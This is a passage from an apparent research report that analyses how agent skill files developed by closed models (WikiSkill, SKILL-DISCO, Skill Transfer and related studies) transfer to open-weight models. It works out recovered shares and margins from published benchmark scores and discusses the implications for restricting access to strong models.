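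Other skills did mislead the agent. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres without hedging, so the agent converted the measurements and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too, which makes this example less clear.

A model that has already finished the task has had more chances to discover such mistakes, but it needs something to reveal them, such as a failed test or a person who knows the right answer. In Hugging Face's session, people checked Claude's work and supplied documentation. Some of the knowledge in a file made this way therefore comes from the user, and a less knowledgeable user might get a worse file from the same model.

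Some evidence suggests that testing a skill while writing it helps. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* presents Skill-α, a method that builds a skill through small edits and compares how well an agent performs before and after each one. It beat the strongest rival method by 3.3 points on one benchmark and 6.7 on another.

Hugging Face's published example can't settle the dispute. In its tutorial, upskill generates the 520-token skill from a one-line description of the task, and the saved session is offered as an alternative starting point. The tool tested and revised the skill, but it's unclear how much of the skill came from Claude's work on the kernel.

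Skills written from solved tasks can record an answer instead of a method. In SkillsBench, the clearest success for a self-written skill came on a task to repair a web page whose layout jumped around. The skill listed the exact components at fault and the elements that the check would inspect. The agent passed every time with this skill and failed every time with the human-written one, but such a list would be no use on a different page. Measuring how much capability an exported file carries therefore requires testing it on problems that the original session didn't include.

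### An ordinary practice on a permitted task

The example does show that skill export is ordinary and needs few resources. It takes one session with a closed model, a page of text and a computer that can run a small open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Writing custom kernels with code agents* now offers kernel skills for several kinds of hardware, which users can load in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or OpenCode. For the current version of SkillsBench, Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills in public collections, up from 37,000 in January 2026, though the total may count a skill twice if it appears in more than one collection.

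Hugging Face's example provides no evidence about tasks that the source model refuses, because Claude had no reason to refuse a request for faster GPU code. SkillsBench is somewhat closer in subject because it includes seven cybersecurity tasks, on which skills raised the average pass rate from 29.5% to 48.4%. But some of those tasks are defensive, such as detecting intrusions, and the skills came from people rather than a restricted model.

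GPU code is also unusually easy to check, because a user can run it, time it and ask for a correction within minutes. When trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, the source model gets fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so the saved procedure is likely to contain more of them.

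## WikiSkill and SKILL-DISCO: how much performance moves with the file

Hugging Face's upskill example left open whether an exported skill helps with problems its author never saw, and whether the receiving model could have written an equally good one itself. WikiSkill, a method Google Research published in August 2026, provides figures on both. Tang and colleagues developed skills with a closed model, ran them on four open-weight models, and compared them with skills those models wrote themselves. SKILL-DISCO, a Microsoft Research method from June, transfers procedures mainly as program code. Both teams used harmless tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and finding objects in a simulated house.

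### How WikiSkill develops a skill

WikiSkill works by trial and error on tasks with known answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model attempts a set of training tasks with its current skills, and the system saves a full record of each attempt.
2. An agent called the Wiki Maintainer reads up to five failed and three successful attempts. It records recurring errors and useful strategies in a set of notes, the wiki.
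3. Another agent, the Skill Proposer, reads the wiki, the results with the correct answers, and any attempts it wants to inspect. It then creates one skill or edits an existing one.
4. The model attempts separate validation tasks with the changed skill. The system keeps the change only if the score beats the previous best, but the wiki records rejected changes too, so that the Proposer can avoid repeating them.

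In one run on household tasks, Qwen-3.6-27B kept picking up an object, examining it and putting it back. The first proposed skill didn't raise the validation score, so the system dropped it. The next skill, which included a rule never to return an item to the place it came from, passed validation. A later edit added a rule to perform each type of operation only once per item.

Tang and colleagues ran eight rounds, and on average the system accepted between two and three of the eight proposals. For spreadsheets, the whole process took about 1,000 attempts. There were 40 on validation tasks before the first round, then 80 on training tasks and 40 on validation tasks in every round. This is far more work than the single session behind a skill in Hugging Face's tutorial. The resulting skills were still short, averaging 81 lines for Gemini and about 120 to 130 for the Qwen models.

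The final scores come from test tasks that weren't used to develop the skill. Tang and colleagues repeated the whole process three times and averaged the results. They also put the full text of each skill into the model's instructions, so no model could overlook its skill, as some agents did in SkillsBench.

### Gemini's skills on open-weight models

The closed source model was Gemini-3.5-Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models. The receiving models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's own Gemma-4-31B. The study used five benchmarks:

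- **LiveMathematicianBench** has 124 multiple-choice problems in advanced mathematics, which the model solves without tools.
- **SealQA** has 85 factual questions that require web searches.
- **SpreadsheetBench** has 280 tasks in which the model writes code to change tables.
- **OfficeQA** has 172 questions about a large collection of old US Treasury bulletins.
- **ALFWorld** has 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, such as finding an object and heating it.

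Gemini solved every ALFWorld validation task before it had any skill, so the system had nothing to improve and produced no file to export. That leaves four benchmarks and 16 pairings of benchmark and receiving model. Each cell below shows the score in per cent without a skill and then with Gemini's:

| Model | Mathematics | Web search | Spreadsheets | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 29.1 → 62.6 | 32.5 → 37.3 | 14.6 → 23.0 | 30.2 → 32.2 |
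| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.2 → 53.0 | 26.3 → 39.6 | 24.3 → 48.8 | 35.9 → 40.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.9 → 65.1 | 27.5 → 51.0 | 40.8 → 76.0 | 42.1 → 52.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.9 → 61.8 | 30.6 → 37.7 | 48.3 → 68.8 | 43.3 → 43.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash (source) | 33.0 → 72.6 | 29.4 → 44.7 | 50.5 → 76.6 | 48.6 → 60.7 |

All 16 scores rose, one by only 0.1 points. The mean gain, calculated from these figures, is 17.0 points. With Gemini's skills, Qwen-3.6-27B averaged 61.2% over the four benchmarks. Gemini averaged 40.4% without skills and 63.7% with them. A page or two of text therefore raised an open-weight model's average well above the closed model's average without skills and close to its average with them.

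The long documents were the exception for most receiving models. Tang and colleagues found that smaller models tend to get distracted by long texts and return to their usual way of reading, even when a skill gives them a search procedure. That doesn't explain the result for Gemma, the largest of the four, which gained almost nothing from any model's OfficeQA skill, including its own.

### Recovered share

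A gain in points doesn't show how close the receiving model came to the source model. The recovered share does. It is the part of the gap between the receiving model without skills and the source model with its own skill that the exported file closes:

```
                  receiving model with exported skill − receiving model without skills
recovered share = --------------------------------------------------------------------
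                  source model with its own skill − receiving model without skills
```

For Qwen-3.5-9B on spreadsheets, the exported skill added 48.8 − 24.3 = 24.5 points. The gap to Gemini was 76.6 − 24.3 = 52.3 points, so the recovered share is 24.5 / 52.3, or 47%. All the shares below are arithmetic on Tang and colleagues' scores, not figures from their paper:

| Receiving model | Mathematics | Web search | Spreadsheets | Long documents |
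|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 77% | 39% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56% | 72% | 47% | 19% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 81% | 137% | 98% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72% | 50% | 72% | 1% |

On spreadsheets, the same file closes 14% of the gap for the smallest Qwen and 98% for the largest. In mathematics, the smallest model closes 77% of the gap. Spreadsheet tasks give a weak model more chances to go wrong because they require working code over several steps, while the mathematics problems take one step and no tools.

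A share above 100% means the receiving model outscored the source. Qwen-3.6-27B did so on web search, scoring 51.0% to Gemini's 44.7%. The web search shares are the least reliable because the gaps are small (12 to 18 points) and each of the 85 questions is worth 1.2 points, so a few lucky answers can change a share a lot.

*SkillAdam* (2026) measures transfer differently, dividing the receiving model's score by the source model's score to get a "retention ratio". By this measure, skills that GPT-5.5 developed retained 81.3% of its performance on GPT-5.4-mini. But the ratio also counts what the receiving model could already do without the skill. Gemma's ratio on long documents would be 71%, although Gemini's skill added only 0.1 points.

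*D-Skill* (2026) comes closer to recovered share, since it measures how much of the gap between a weaker "student" model and a stronger "teacher" model a skill closes. However, it runs the teacher without a skill. This measure wouldn't work for WikiSkill's mathematics results, because Gemini without a skill scored slightly below two of the models it was supposed to teach.

### What the closed model added

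Recovered share measures how well a procedure transfers to another model, but it can be high even when the closed model wasn't needed. Qwen-3.6-27B scored 76.0% with Gemini's spreadsheet skill and 81.7% with a skill it had developed itself. The second score is higher than Gemini's own result.

The margin over self-made skills captures this. It is the receiving model's score with the exported skill minus its score with a skill it developed itself. These margins, in percentage points, are again arithmetic on the published scores:

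| Receiving model | Mathematics | Web search | Spreadsheets | Long documents | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | +12.9 | −2.1 | +1.9 | +3.7 | +4.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | −3.3 | −3.5 | +15.2 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | +3.2 | +9.4 | −5.7 | −1.2 | +1.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +5.1 | −3.5 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

Over the 16 pairings, self-made skills raised scores by 15.0 points on average and Gemini's skills by 17.0, a mean margin of 2.0 points in Gemini's favor. Gemini's skill did better in eight pairings, worse in seven, and equally well in one. The median margin is 0.4 points, and the mean would be 0.3 without two large margins.

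For access control, the margin matters more than the 17-point gain. If Google had somehow stopped all 16 transfers, the users' open-weight models could still have developed their own skills, and the users would have lost about 2 points on average.

They might have lost even less, because they could also have used skills from another open-weight model. Three of the receiving models ran skills from both Gemini and Qwen-3.6-27B, and Qwen's did about 2 points better on average. The largest margin in the table, 15.2 points for Qwen-3.5-9B on spreadsheets, disappears in this comparison, because that model scored 48.8% with Gemini's skill and 50.5% with Qwen-3.6-27B's. In 11 of the 16 pairings, at least one skill from an open-weight model beat Gemini's. That count somewhat favors the open-weight models, since it picks the best of several skills after the results are known.

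Much of the benefit seems to come from the method used to develop the skills. When Tang and colleagues removed the wiki, Gemini's average with its own skills fell from 63.7% to 48.7%. Older methods also sometimes produced much weaker self-made skills. Gemma's own mathematics skill scored 56.7% when developed with WikiSkill but 40.1% with SkillOpt, a rival method. Gemini's skill would have beaten the SkillOpt version by nearly 22 points, compared with 5 for the WikiSkill version. The margin is therefore small only if the user has a good way to develop skills, although anyone can now read how WikiSkill works.

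The margin also doesn't account for the effort saved. A model needs about 1,000 attempts and a set of tasks with correct answers to develop its own spreadsheet skill, while someone who receives Gemini's file needs neither.

*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) found a similar pattern between two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other model's skills improved 11 of 12 results, by 4.2 points on average, but each model did better on average with its own skills.

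### Weaker models as sources

The case for restricting a strong model would be clearer if strong models reliably wrote the best skills. Several studies suggest that they don't.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks in six technology-company roles. The study developed skills from different models' recorded attempts and tested them across models. With skills from a single source model, test accuracy ranged from 36.0% to 59.4%, and skills from weaker models transferred better than those from stronger ones. With skills that drew on several models' attempts, accuracy reached 73.1%.

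Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts are useful because they contain mistakes to learn from. A model that succeeds at once may leave no record of the mistakes it avoided, so its skill won't warn a weaker model about them. They didn't test this explanation directly, but other results fit it. In *SkillGen* (2026), the small model Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the best skills for the household tasks on average, and GPT-5.4-Nano wrote the best for a science simulator. Of 120 transfers between different models, 70% did no harm and 42% raised the score by more than 5 points.

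In WikiSkill, too, the smallest model wrote a better mathematics skill for Gemma than Gemini did (73.1% against 61.8%). But it also produced the worst case of negative transfer, where a model scores lower with another model's skill than with no skill. Its spreadsheet skill cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1% and Gemma's from 48.3% to 37.1%.

Tang and colleagues looked at why Gemini did so badly. The skill recommended single-line Python commands and special rules for converting text, which helped the small model avoid errors. Gemini could have written one complete script, but the skill steered it away from that. The skill also split diagnosis into many small checks, so Gemini could reach its step limit before it finished.

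Only seven of the 56 transfers in the study ended below the score without a skill, and only three of those fell by more than 2 points. Small falls may be due to chance. Zhang and Long (2026) warn in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* that lower raw scores on individual SkillsBench tasks cannot show that a skill did harm. A fall of 32 points over 280 spreadsheet tasks is much harder to attribute to chance.

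None of Gemini's own skills caused negative transfer. A strong model's skill can also hurt a weak model, though, and *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewriting the skill for the weaker model can help.

Skills can also become too specialised for one kind of work. Belikova and colleagues developed two versions of a skill for PDF files, one for project managers and one for data scientists. The versions raised scores by 11.7 and 6.2 points in the roles they were developed for, but swapping them lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A shared skill file may therefore contain procedures that suit only the job of the person who shared it.

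If modest models can write skills this good, restricting access to the strongest model withholds less capability than its test scores suggest. This applies to tasks that modest models can sometimes complete, as they could in all these studies.

### SKILL-DISCO's library of code

WikiSkill exports mostly written guidance that a model has to interpret. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) turns a procedure into Python functions that the receiving model can call.

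The household-task experiment started with GPT-4o, a closed model, and 200 training tasks. A model rewrites each successful attempt as a program, splits it into parts such as finding an object, and groups the parts that follow the same pattern. It then writes one function for each group. The system tests the functions on other tasks, has the model rewrite any that fail, and discards those that keep failing. The final library had only five functions.

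One function takes a list of places and the name of an object. It checks each place in turn, opening any that are closed, until it finds the object. The receiving model still chooses what to look for and where, but the function carries out the search.

The receiving model's instructions contain only each function's name, inputs and description, so nearly all of the procedure is executable code. With the library, GPT-4o averaged 3.2 turns per household task, 2.6 of which called a function. Calls replaced 5.6 basic actions on average and 33 at most.

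Guo and colleagues gave the same library, unchanged, to other models. They also built a library of 20 functions for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Each cell shows the success rate in per cent without and with the library:

| Receiving model | Household tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (open-weight) | 61.2 → 91.0 | 10.1 → 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open-weight) | 54.5 → 98.5 | 21.2 → 23.9 |
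| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 → 94.8 | 18.0 → 18.0 |
| GPT-4o (source) | 96.3 → 99.3 | 23.9 → 29.1 |

The paper reports an 80.8% gain for Qwen3.5-9B on the household tasks. This is a relative increase, equal to 44 percentage points. On the web tasks, the 85.3% relative gain it reports for Qwen3.5-4B is only 8.6 points.

With the library, Qwen3.5-9B scored 98.5% and GPT-4o, the model that produced the library, scored 99.3%. Guo and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3.5-9B surpassed GPT-4o, but they are using GPT-4o's score without the library, 96.3%, and the difference is only three of the 134 test tasks. The recovered share is still very high, at 98% (44.0 / 44.8), compared with 34% for the same model on the web tasks. Both shares are calculated from the published scores.

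The web result shows that success depends heavily on the setting. ALFWorld accepts a small set of commands and responds predictably, which suits a fixed program. Websites vary more, and 21.5% of function calls there ended in an error, compared with none in ALFWorld's household tasks. Guo and colleagues designed their method for settings with a limited set of states and actions, and expect no benefit for work such as writing or reading comprehension.

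It's unclear how much of Qwen's improvement required code. Guo and colleagues tested replacing the functions with plain-language procedures only on GPT-4o, which scored 97.0% with the text and 99.3% with the code. GPT-4o had little room to improve, so this result doesn't show how well a weaker model would do with text alone. In WikiSkill, a written skill from Qwen-3.6-27B raised Qwen-3.5-9B from 34.7% to 70.2% on the same household benchmark. The two studies used different harnesses, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but code may well help a small model more than text does.

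Code has mixed implications for a provider because it demands less of the receiving model but is more tied to one setting. Running Qwen3.5-9B with the library cost about a thirtieth as much per household task as running GPT-4o with it. But the household functions send commands to the simulator and would be useless in a program that takes different commands.

Guo and colleagues never had Qwen3.5-9B build a library from its own successful attempts, although it solved more than half of the household tasks unaided and so would have had plenty of material. The experiment therefore doesn't show how GPT-4o's skills compare with ones Qwen3.5-9B could have made itself, and the 44 points can't count as capability that only GPT-4o could have supplied.

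### When the margin could be larger

WikiSkill gave every model favourable conditions for developing its own skills. The tasks had known answers, a computer could score each attempt, and even the weakest model solved some of them unaided. The small margin may not hold without those conditions.

Without scores, a model can't tell which changes help, and the skills it writes can be much worse. Li and colleagues report that skills models wrote before attempting SkillsBench tasks lowered results on three combinations of model and harness, while human-written skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same three. In financial work, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found that expert-curated skills raised the mean score from 0.366 to 0.528, but self-generated skills raised it only to 0.371. People wrote or selected the better skills in both studies, so neither measures what a closed model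 would add. But both show that self-generated skills sometimes provide almost no benefit, in which case an exported skill that worked would have a large advantage over them.

The source model would also lack scores, and it might write a poor skill too. But a model that usually gets the task right needs less correction, and its attempts can guide a weaker model. D-Skill uses this idea by comparing a teacher's and a student's attempts at the same tasks, without an answer key, and writing the differences into a skill.

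The margin could also grow if the source model were far stronger than the receiving one. Gemini was a weak test of this because its average without skills was 40.4%, only slightly above Gemma's 39.0%.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, show what might happen with a larger gap. Using two models and three benchmarks, they built each skill from five recorded attempts and varied how many had succeeded. In all six combinations, skills built from five successes raised the score above the no-skill baseline, while those built from five failures lowered it. With GPT-5.3-Codex on one set of command-line tasks, the success rate was 59% without a skill, 75% with a skill from five successes, and 52% with a skill from five failures.

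These results also qualify the finding about weaker sources. On the same command-line tasks, skills made from a mixture of three successful attempts and two failed ones did best, at 78%. Some failures seem to make a skill better, but a model that never succeeds has no working procedure to record. However, Jiang and colleagues appear to have tested the skills on the same tasks that the attempts came from, so some successful attempts may have passed on answers as well as methods.

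They also offer a possible reason for the small margin in WikiSkill. In 65.7% of the cases they classified, a skill helped by keeping the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, and in only 4.5% by supplying a missing fact. A model can learn to work more reliably from its own mistakes, but a stronger source model would have more to offer when the task needs a fact or technique that the model never comes across on its own.

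However, a receiving model may fail to follow a skill from a much stronger source model, as Qwen-3.5-4B mostly did on spreadsheets. Stronger models also gain more from skills they write themselves. Averaged over all five benchmarks, self-made skills added 12.3 points for the smallest Qwen model and 23.9 for the largest.

Restricted models such as Claude Mythos could differ from Gemini in these respects. On the tasks that led to the restrictions, a public model might have few successes to develop its own skill from. A computer can check the answers to some security tests, which would make the restricted model's help less necessary. For other dangerous work, a user may be unable to run many trials, which would make a procedure that someone else has already worked out more useful. None of these studies measured the margin for a restricted model or a dangerous task, so the 2-point figure can't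 be applied to either.

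## The Skill Transfer experiment: when a weaker model cannot follow the procedure

A skill file that helps a strong model can make a weaker one perform worse than it would with no file. Lan and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, saw this in six of the eight cases they tested. They suspect that a strong model supplies steps missing from the file and a weak model does not, so they tried adding those steps. All their tasks were harmless: editing spreadsheets, finding figures in old US Treasury bulletins, and analysing tables of data.

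### The same file on strong and weak models

Each comparison gave a strong and a weak model the same tools and skill. GPT-5.4 was the strong OpenAI model, and GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini were the weak ones. Both weak models attempted all three kinds of task. Among Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B was the strong one. The weak ones were Qwen3.5-4B, which attempted the spreadsheets, and Qwen3.5-2B, which attempted the data analysis. Each Qwen name ends with the model's size in billions of weights.

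The spreadsheet skill was Anthropic's own, and the rest were public skills from third parties. No strong model had written its skill, so this wasn't skill export in the strict sense. But every skill raised the strong model's score, by between 1.3 and 8.5 points. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each model passed:

| Task | Weak model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Strong model, original skill |
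|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| Treasury documents | GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| Treasury documents | GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| Data analysis | GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Data analysis | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
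| Data analysis | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

The original skill helped GPT-4.1-mini with spreadsheets and GPT-5.4-mini with data analysis, and lowered scores everywhere else. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score from 22.0% to 15.5%, but raised Qwen3.5-122B's from 55.0% to 59.5%. Some of the drops involve few tasks, such as GPT-4.1-mini's drop from 12 to 6 correct answers out of 70 on the Treasury documents. Qwen3.5-2B's drop from 29 to 11 correct answers out of 150 is much harder to attribute to chance.

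*SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different set of skills. Qwen3-30B did worse with unmodified skills than with no skill in 11 of 14 categories of work. Across eight models, skills lowered the score on 15% of tasks, but the figure was 7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for Qwen3-30B.

Missing steps can explain why a skill fails to help, but they don't fully explain why a model does worse with a skill than without one. One likely reason is that the skill replaces a method the weaker model already knew. Chen and colleagues describe a skill for making slides that recommends PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library. Mistral's Devstral Small mistook the library for a command-line program and kept running commands that didn't work. Without the skill, it used a Python library and scored 95 out of 100.

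Something similar may have happened with Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, which includes the instruction to always write Excel formulas instead of calculating values in Python. This is good advice for office work because the totals update when someone changes the data. But the usual Python tool saves a formula without its result, so the agent must also recalculate the workbook. A weak model that mishandles the recalculation could leave cells wrong or empty, when it might have written the right number by calculating it in Python.

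Weaker models don't always gain less from skills. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found larger relative gains for the smaller models in several families, such as GPT-5.4 nano compared with GPT-5.4. However, its comparison favours runs with skills by design, so the gains don't reliably show that the models did better work.

### Finding and adding the missing steps

Lan and colleagues repaired each file by comparing how the strong and weak models did the same tasks:

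1. The strong model attempts 20 training tasks with the original skill, up to five times each. The system drops any task it never solves, since there is no successful run to learn from.
2. The weak model attempts the remaining tasks with the current skill.
3. A language model turns each pair of runs into two lists of steps and labels every step by its role, such as preparing, doing the main work, checking, or saving the result.
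4. Another model compares the lists. It looks for steps that the weak model skipped, did carelessly, did in the wrong order or shouldn't have taken, and groups problems that recur across tasks.
5. A further model edits the skill to deal with these problems, and the weak model tries again.

The loop runs for up to six rounds. The system keeps the version that scores best on 30 validation tasks, and the results in the table come from separate test tasks.

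In one spreadsheet experiment, an early edit had led GPT-4.1-mini to recalculate its workbooks, but it often stopped when the recalculation finished without errors, even though an error-free recalculation doesn't show that the right numbers are in the right cells. In one task, the model only confirmed that the output file existed. In another, it checked row 4 when the answer belonged in row 3. GPT-5.4 usually reopened the workbook and read the cells it had changed. The diagnosis therefore called for a stricter rule requiring the model to reopen the file, check the cells named in the request and several of the edited rows, and confirm that an unrelated cell hasn't changed.

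Such edits can add a lot of text. The repair for GPT-5.4-mini removed 63 lines from Anthropic's skill and added 79, and one new instruction is several hundred words long. The edited skill is harder to read than the original, which may be a problem for the smallest models.

To measure how similar two runs are, Lan and colleagues calculate the cheapest way to turn one list of steps into the other. Adding or removing a step costs 1. Matching two steps costs nothing if they have the same role and technique, 0.5 if only the role is the same, 0.75 if only the technique is the same, and 1 if both differ. They divide the total by the combined number of steps:

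```
distance = lowest total cost / (steps in strong run + steps in weak run)
```

For two five-step runs with a lowest cost of 4.0, the distance is 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. Identical runs have a distance of 0.

The repaired skill produced the smallest distance from the strong model in seven of the eight cases, which Lan and colleagues take as evidence that it works by closing gaps in procedure. But their results also show that working more like the strong model isn't enough, since a model can go through the right steps and still do one of them badly. With the original spreadsheet skill, GPT-5.4-mini's distance from GPT-5.4 fell from 0.227 to 0.111, while its pass rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. In four of the six cases where the original skill made the weak model's results worse, it also made the model's steps more like the strong model's.

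### The best case and the small open models

GPT-4.1-mini made the largest gain, on spreadsheet tasks. It passed 15.5% of them without a skill, 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with the repaired version. GPT-5.4 passed 67.5% with the original skill, 42.0 points more than GPT-4.1-mini, and the repair closed 23.0 points (55%) of that gap.

Recovered share starts from the score without any skill, so it gives a slightly different figure. These shares are arithmetic on the published scores, and treat GPT-5.4 as the source model although it didn't write the skill:

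```
original skill: (25.5 − 15.5) / (67.5 − 15.5) = 10.0 / 52.0 = 19%
repaired skill: (48.5 − 15.5) / (67.5 − 15.5) = 33.0 / 52.0 = 63%
```

The small open-weight models recovered far less. Qwen3.5-4B passed 26.0% of the spreadsheet tasks with the repaired skill, while Qwen3.5-122B passed 59.5% with the original, so the recovered share is 11%. In data analysis, Qwen3.5-2B reached 22.0% against the larger model's 74.0%, a recovered share of 5%. Compared with having no skill, the small models gained eight spreadsheet tasks out of 200 and four data analysis questions out of 150, which could be due to chance. For these two models, the repair mostly undid the damage from the original file.

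GPT-4.1-mini's spreadsheet result is also unusual among the OpenAI models. Its score rose 33 points with a skill, while the gains in the other seven cases ranged from 1.5 to 8.7 points and averaged 5.0. On the Treasury documents, the same model answered just one more question with a skill than without one. GPT-5.4-mini matched GPT-5.4 in data analysis, but it had started less than 9 points behind.

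The repaired files also helped the strong model. GPT-5.4's score on spreadsheets rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the file adapted for GPT-4.1-mini, and to 81.3% with the one adapted for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4 had evidently been skipping some steps too, at least part of the time. A repair can therefore raise the weak model's score without narrowing its gap with the strong one. GPT-5.4-mini was 28.0 points behind GPT-5.4 when both used the original file, and 29.8 points behind when both used the repaired one.

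### Failures of procedure and failures of capability

Lan and colleagues explain the uneven results by distinguishing two kinds of failure. In a procedural failure, the model could carry out every step but skips one or does it at the wrong time, and a clearer file can fix this. In a capability failure, the model can't carry out a step even when the file includes it. For example, a model may get a formula wrong even though the skill specifies that the formula must handle blank cells.

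This fits the results for the small Qwen models, but Lan and colleagues didn't count how many failures were of each kind. The two kinds are also hard to tell apart from a model's output, because a model that omits a step may have overlooked it or may be unable to keep track of a long list of instructions.

Other evidence suggests that steps missing from the file are only part of the problem. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) found that in 86% of runs where weak models failed despite having a skill, the model broke a requirement the skill already stated. Lan and colleagues' repair system allows for this: if a problem persists after an edit, the system must replace the instruction with a different kind, such as a ban or a compulsory check, rather than just add guidance.

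*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) describes two failures by Qwen3-32B. In one, the model chose the right skill but requested it in a format the harness couldn't use, so the harness never loaded the instructions. In the other, a skill listed several ways to turn text into speech, in case the first one failed. The model treated the list as a fixed script and didn't adapt when something went wrong. A more forgiving harness could fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires the model to respond to events that the skill file can't fully cover in advance.

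Some apparent capability failures are problems of wording. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote the same advice for household tasks at three levels of detail. Qwen3-8B completed 32.1% of the tasks without a skill and fewer with each of the three versions. Qwen3-8B completed 57.9% after a stronger model rewrote the skills for it, using feedback from its attempts.

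More detail wasn't always better for smaller models, either. Qwen3-4B did best with the middle version, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did best with the most detailed one. Even with skills tailored to each model, Qwen3-4B still reached only 31.4%, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-32B.

A rewritten skill can also avoid a step that the model can't do. Chen and colleagues test a model on 26 basic abilities, such as writing shell commands or following a procedure with branches, and compare the results with what a skill requires. If the model falls slightly short, their system adds examples or makes the instructions more explicit. If it falls far short, the system looks for another method, such as replacing a Python program with a database query. On Qwen3-30B, the first rewrite raised the average score by 88% in relative terms. After three more rounds, 10 of the 14 skills got full marks. Whether a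 missing ability stops a skill from working therefore depends partly on whether the task can be done another way.

A model's weights can limit it severely on one task and only mildly on another. In *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 developed skills for Qwen3.5-4B. With them, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 30.6% to 81.3% on household tasks, but only from 9.3% to 23.9% on spreadsheet tasks. GPT-5.5, using its own skills, scored 95.5% on the household tasks and 80.7% on the spreadsheet tasks.

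### Who could repair an exported file

Lan and colleagues' method needs a strong model that can solve the training tasks and a way to check the answers. A user with access to the source model could meet the first condition while making the file, by comparing that model's runs with the intended receiving model's failures. Someone who only receives the file doesn't have the source model's runs, so they would have to use another strong model, accept the file as it is, or improve it using only the weak model's attempts.

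A skill can also be improved without a strong model's runs. Lan and colleagues compared their method with EvoSkill, which revises a skill using the weak model's own failures instead. EvoSkill improved on the original file in all eight cases, with about three-fifths of their method's improvement on average. But both small Qwen models still scored lower with the revised skill than with no skill.

Yang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison on spreadsheets, using smaller versions of GPT-5.4:

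| Skill | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 23.5% |
| Developed for GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 26.5% |
| Developed by the smaller model for itself | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| Developed by GPT-5.5 for the smaller model | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Mini did 2.3 points better with the skill developed for GPT-5.4 than with the one it made itself, while nano, the weaker of the two, did 8.9 points worse. Nano benefited much more when GPT-5.5 wrote a skill around nano's own mistakes, so the strong model's help was valuable but had to be adapted to the model using it. If a user sent a weak model's failed attempts to a closed model for correction, the provider's safeguards could still apply to those requests.

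An exported file often has to work in a different harness as well. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a spreadsheet skill that GPT-5.5 developed in Codex scored 81.8% in Claude Code, slightly more than a skill developed in Claude Code itself. For mathematics, the transferred skill added only 1.6 points. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 with a scheduling skill in one harness but 0 with the same skill in another, where a formatting error made its output unreadable. Such failures are weak evidence about the procedure or the model's ability, and a user may be able to fix them easily.

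The strong and weak models in Lan and colleagues' experiment came from the same family, either OpenAI's or Alibaba's, so the results don't show how well the repair would work between a closed model and an open-weight one from another company. WikiSkill showed that ordinary transfer across families can work, and *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports gains of about 35 to 44 points when six other models used skills developed by Claude Opus 4.6. But neither study tested this kind of repair.

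### The limit set by the weights

With Anthropic's unmodified spreadsheet skill, Qwen3.5-122B passed 59.5% of tasks and Qwen3.5-4B passed 15.5%. Both models had the same text and tools, so the 44-point difference comes from the models. This supports the first premise of the argument for API control, that the capability is in the weights. A developer that keeps its weights private still withholds whatever the receiving model can't do even with a carefully written skill file.

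A user who wants a good result has no reason to choose a model as small as Qwen3.5-4B. With the same skill, Qwen3.5-122B came within 8 points of GPT-5.4, and Lan and colleagues ran it on a single data-centre GPU. They also used Qwen3.5-122B for every part of the repair in the Qwen experiments, so a user could do both the work and the repair without sending a request to a closed model's provider. A skill's failure on a small model is therefore weak evidence that it would fail on the best open-weight model a user could run or rent.

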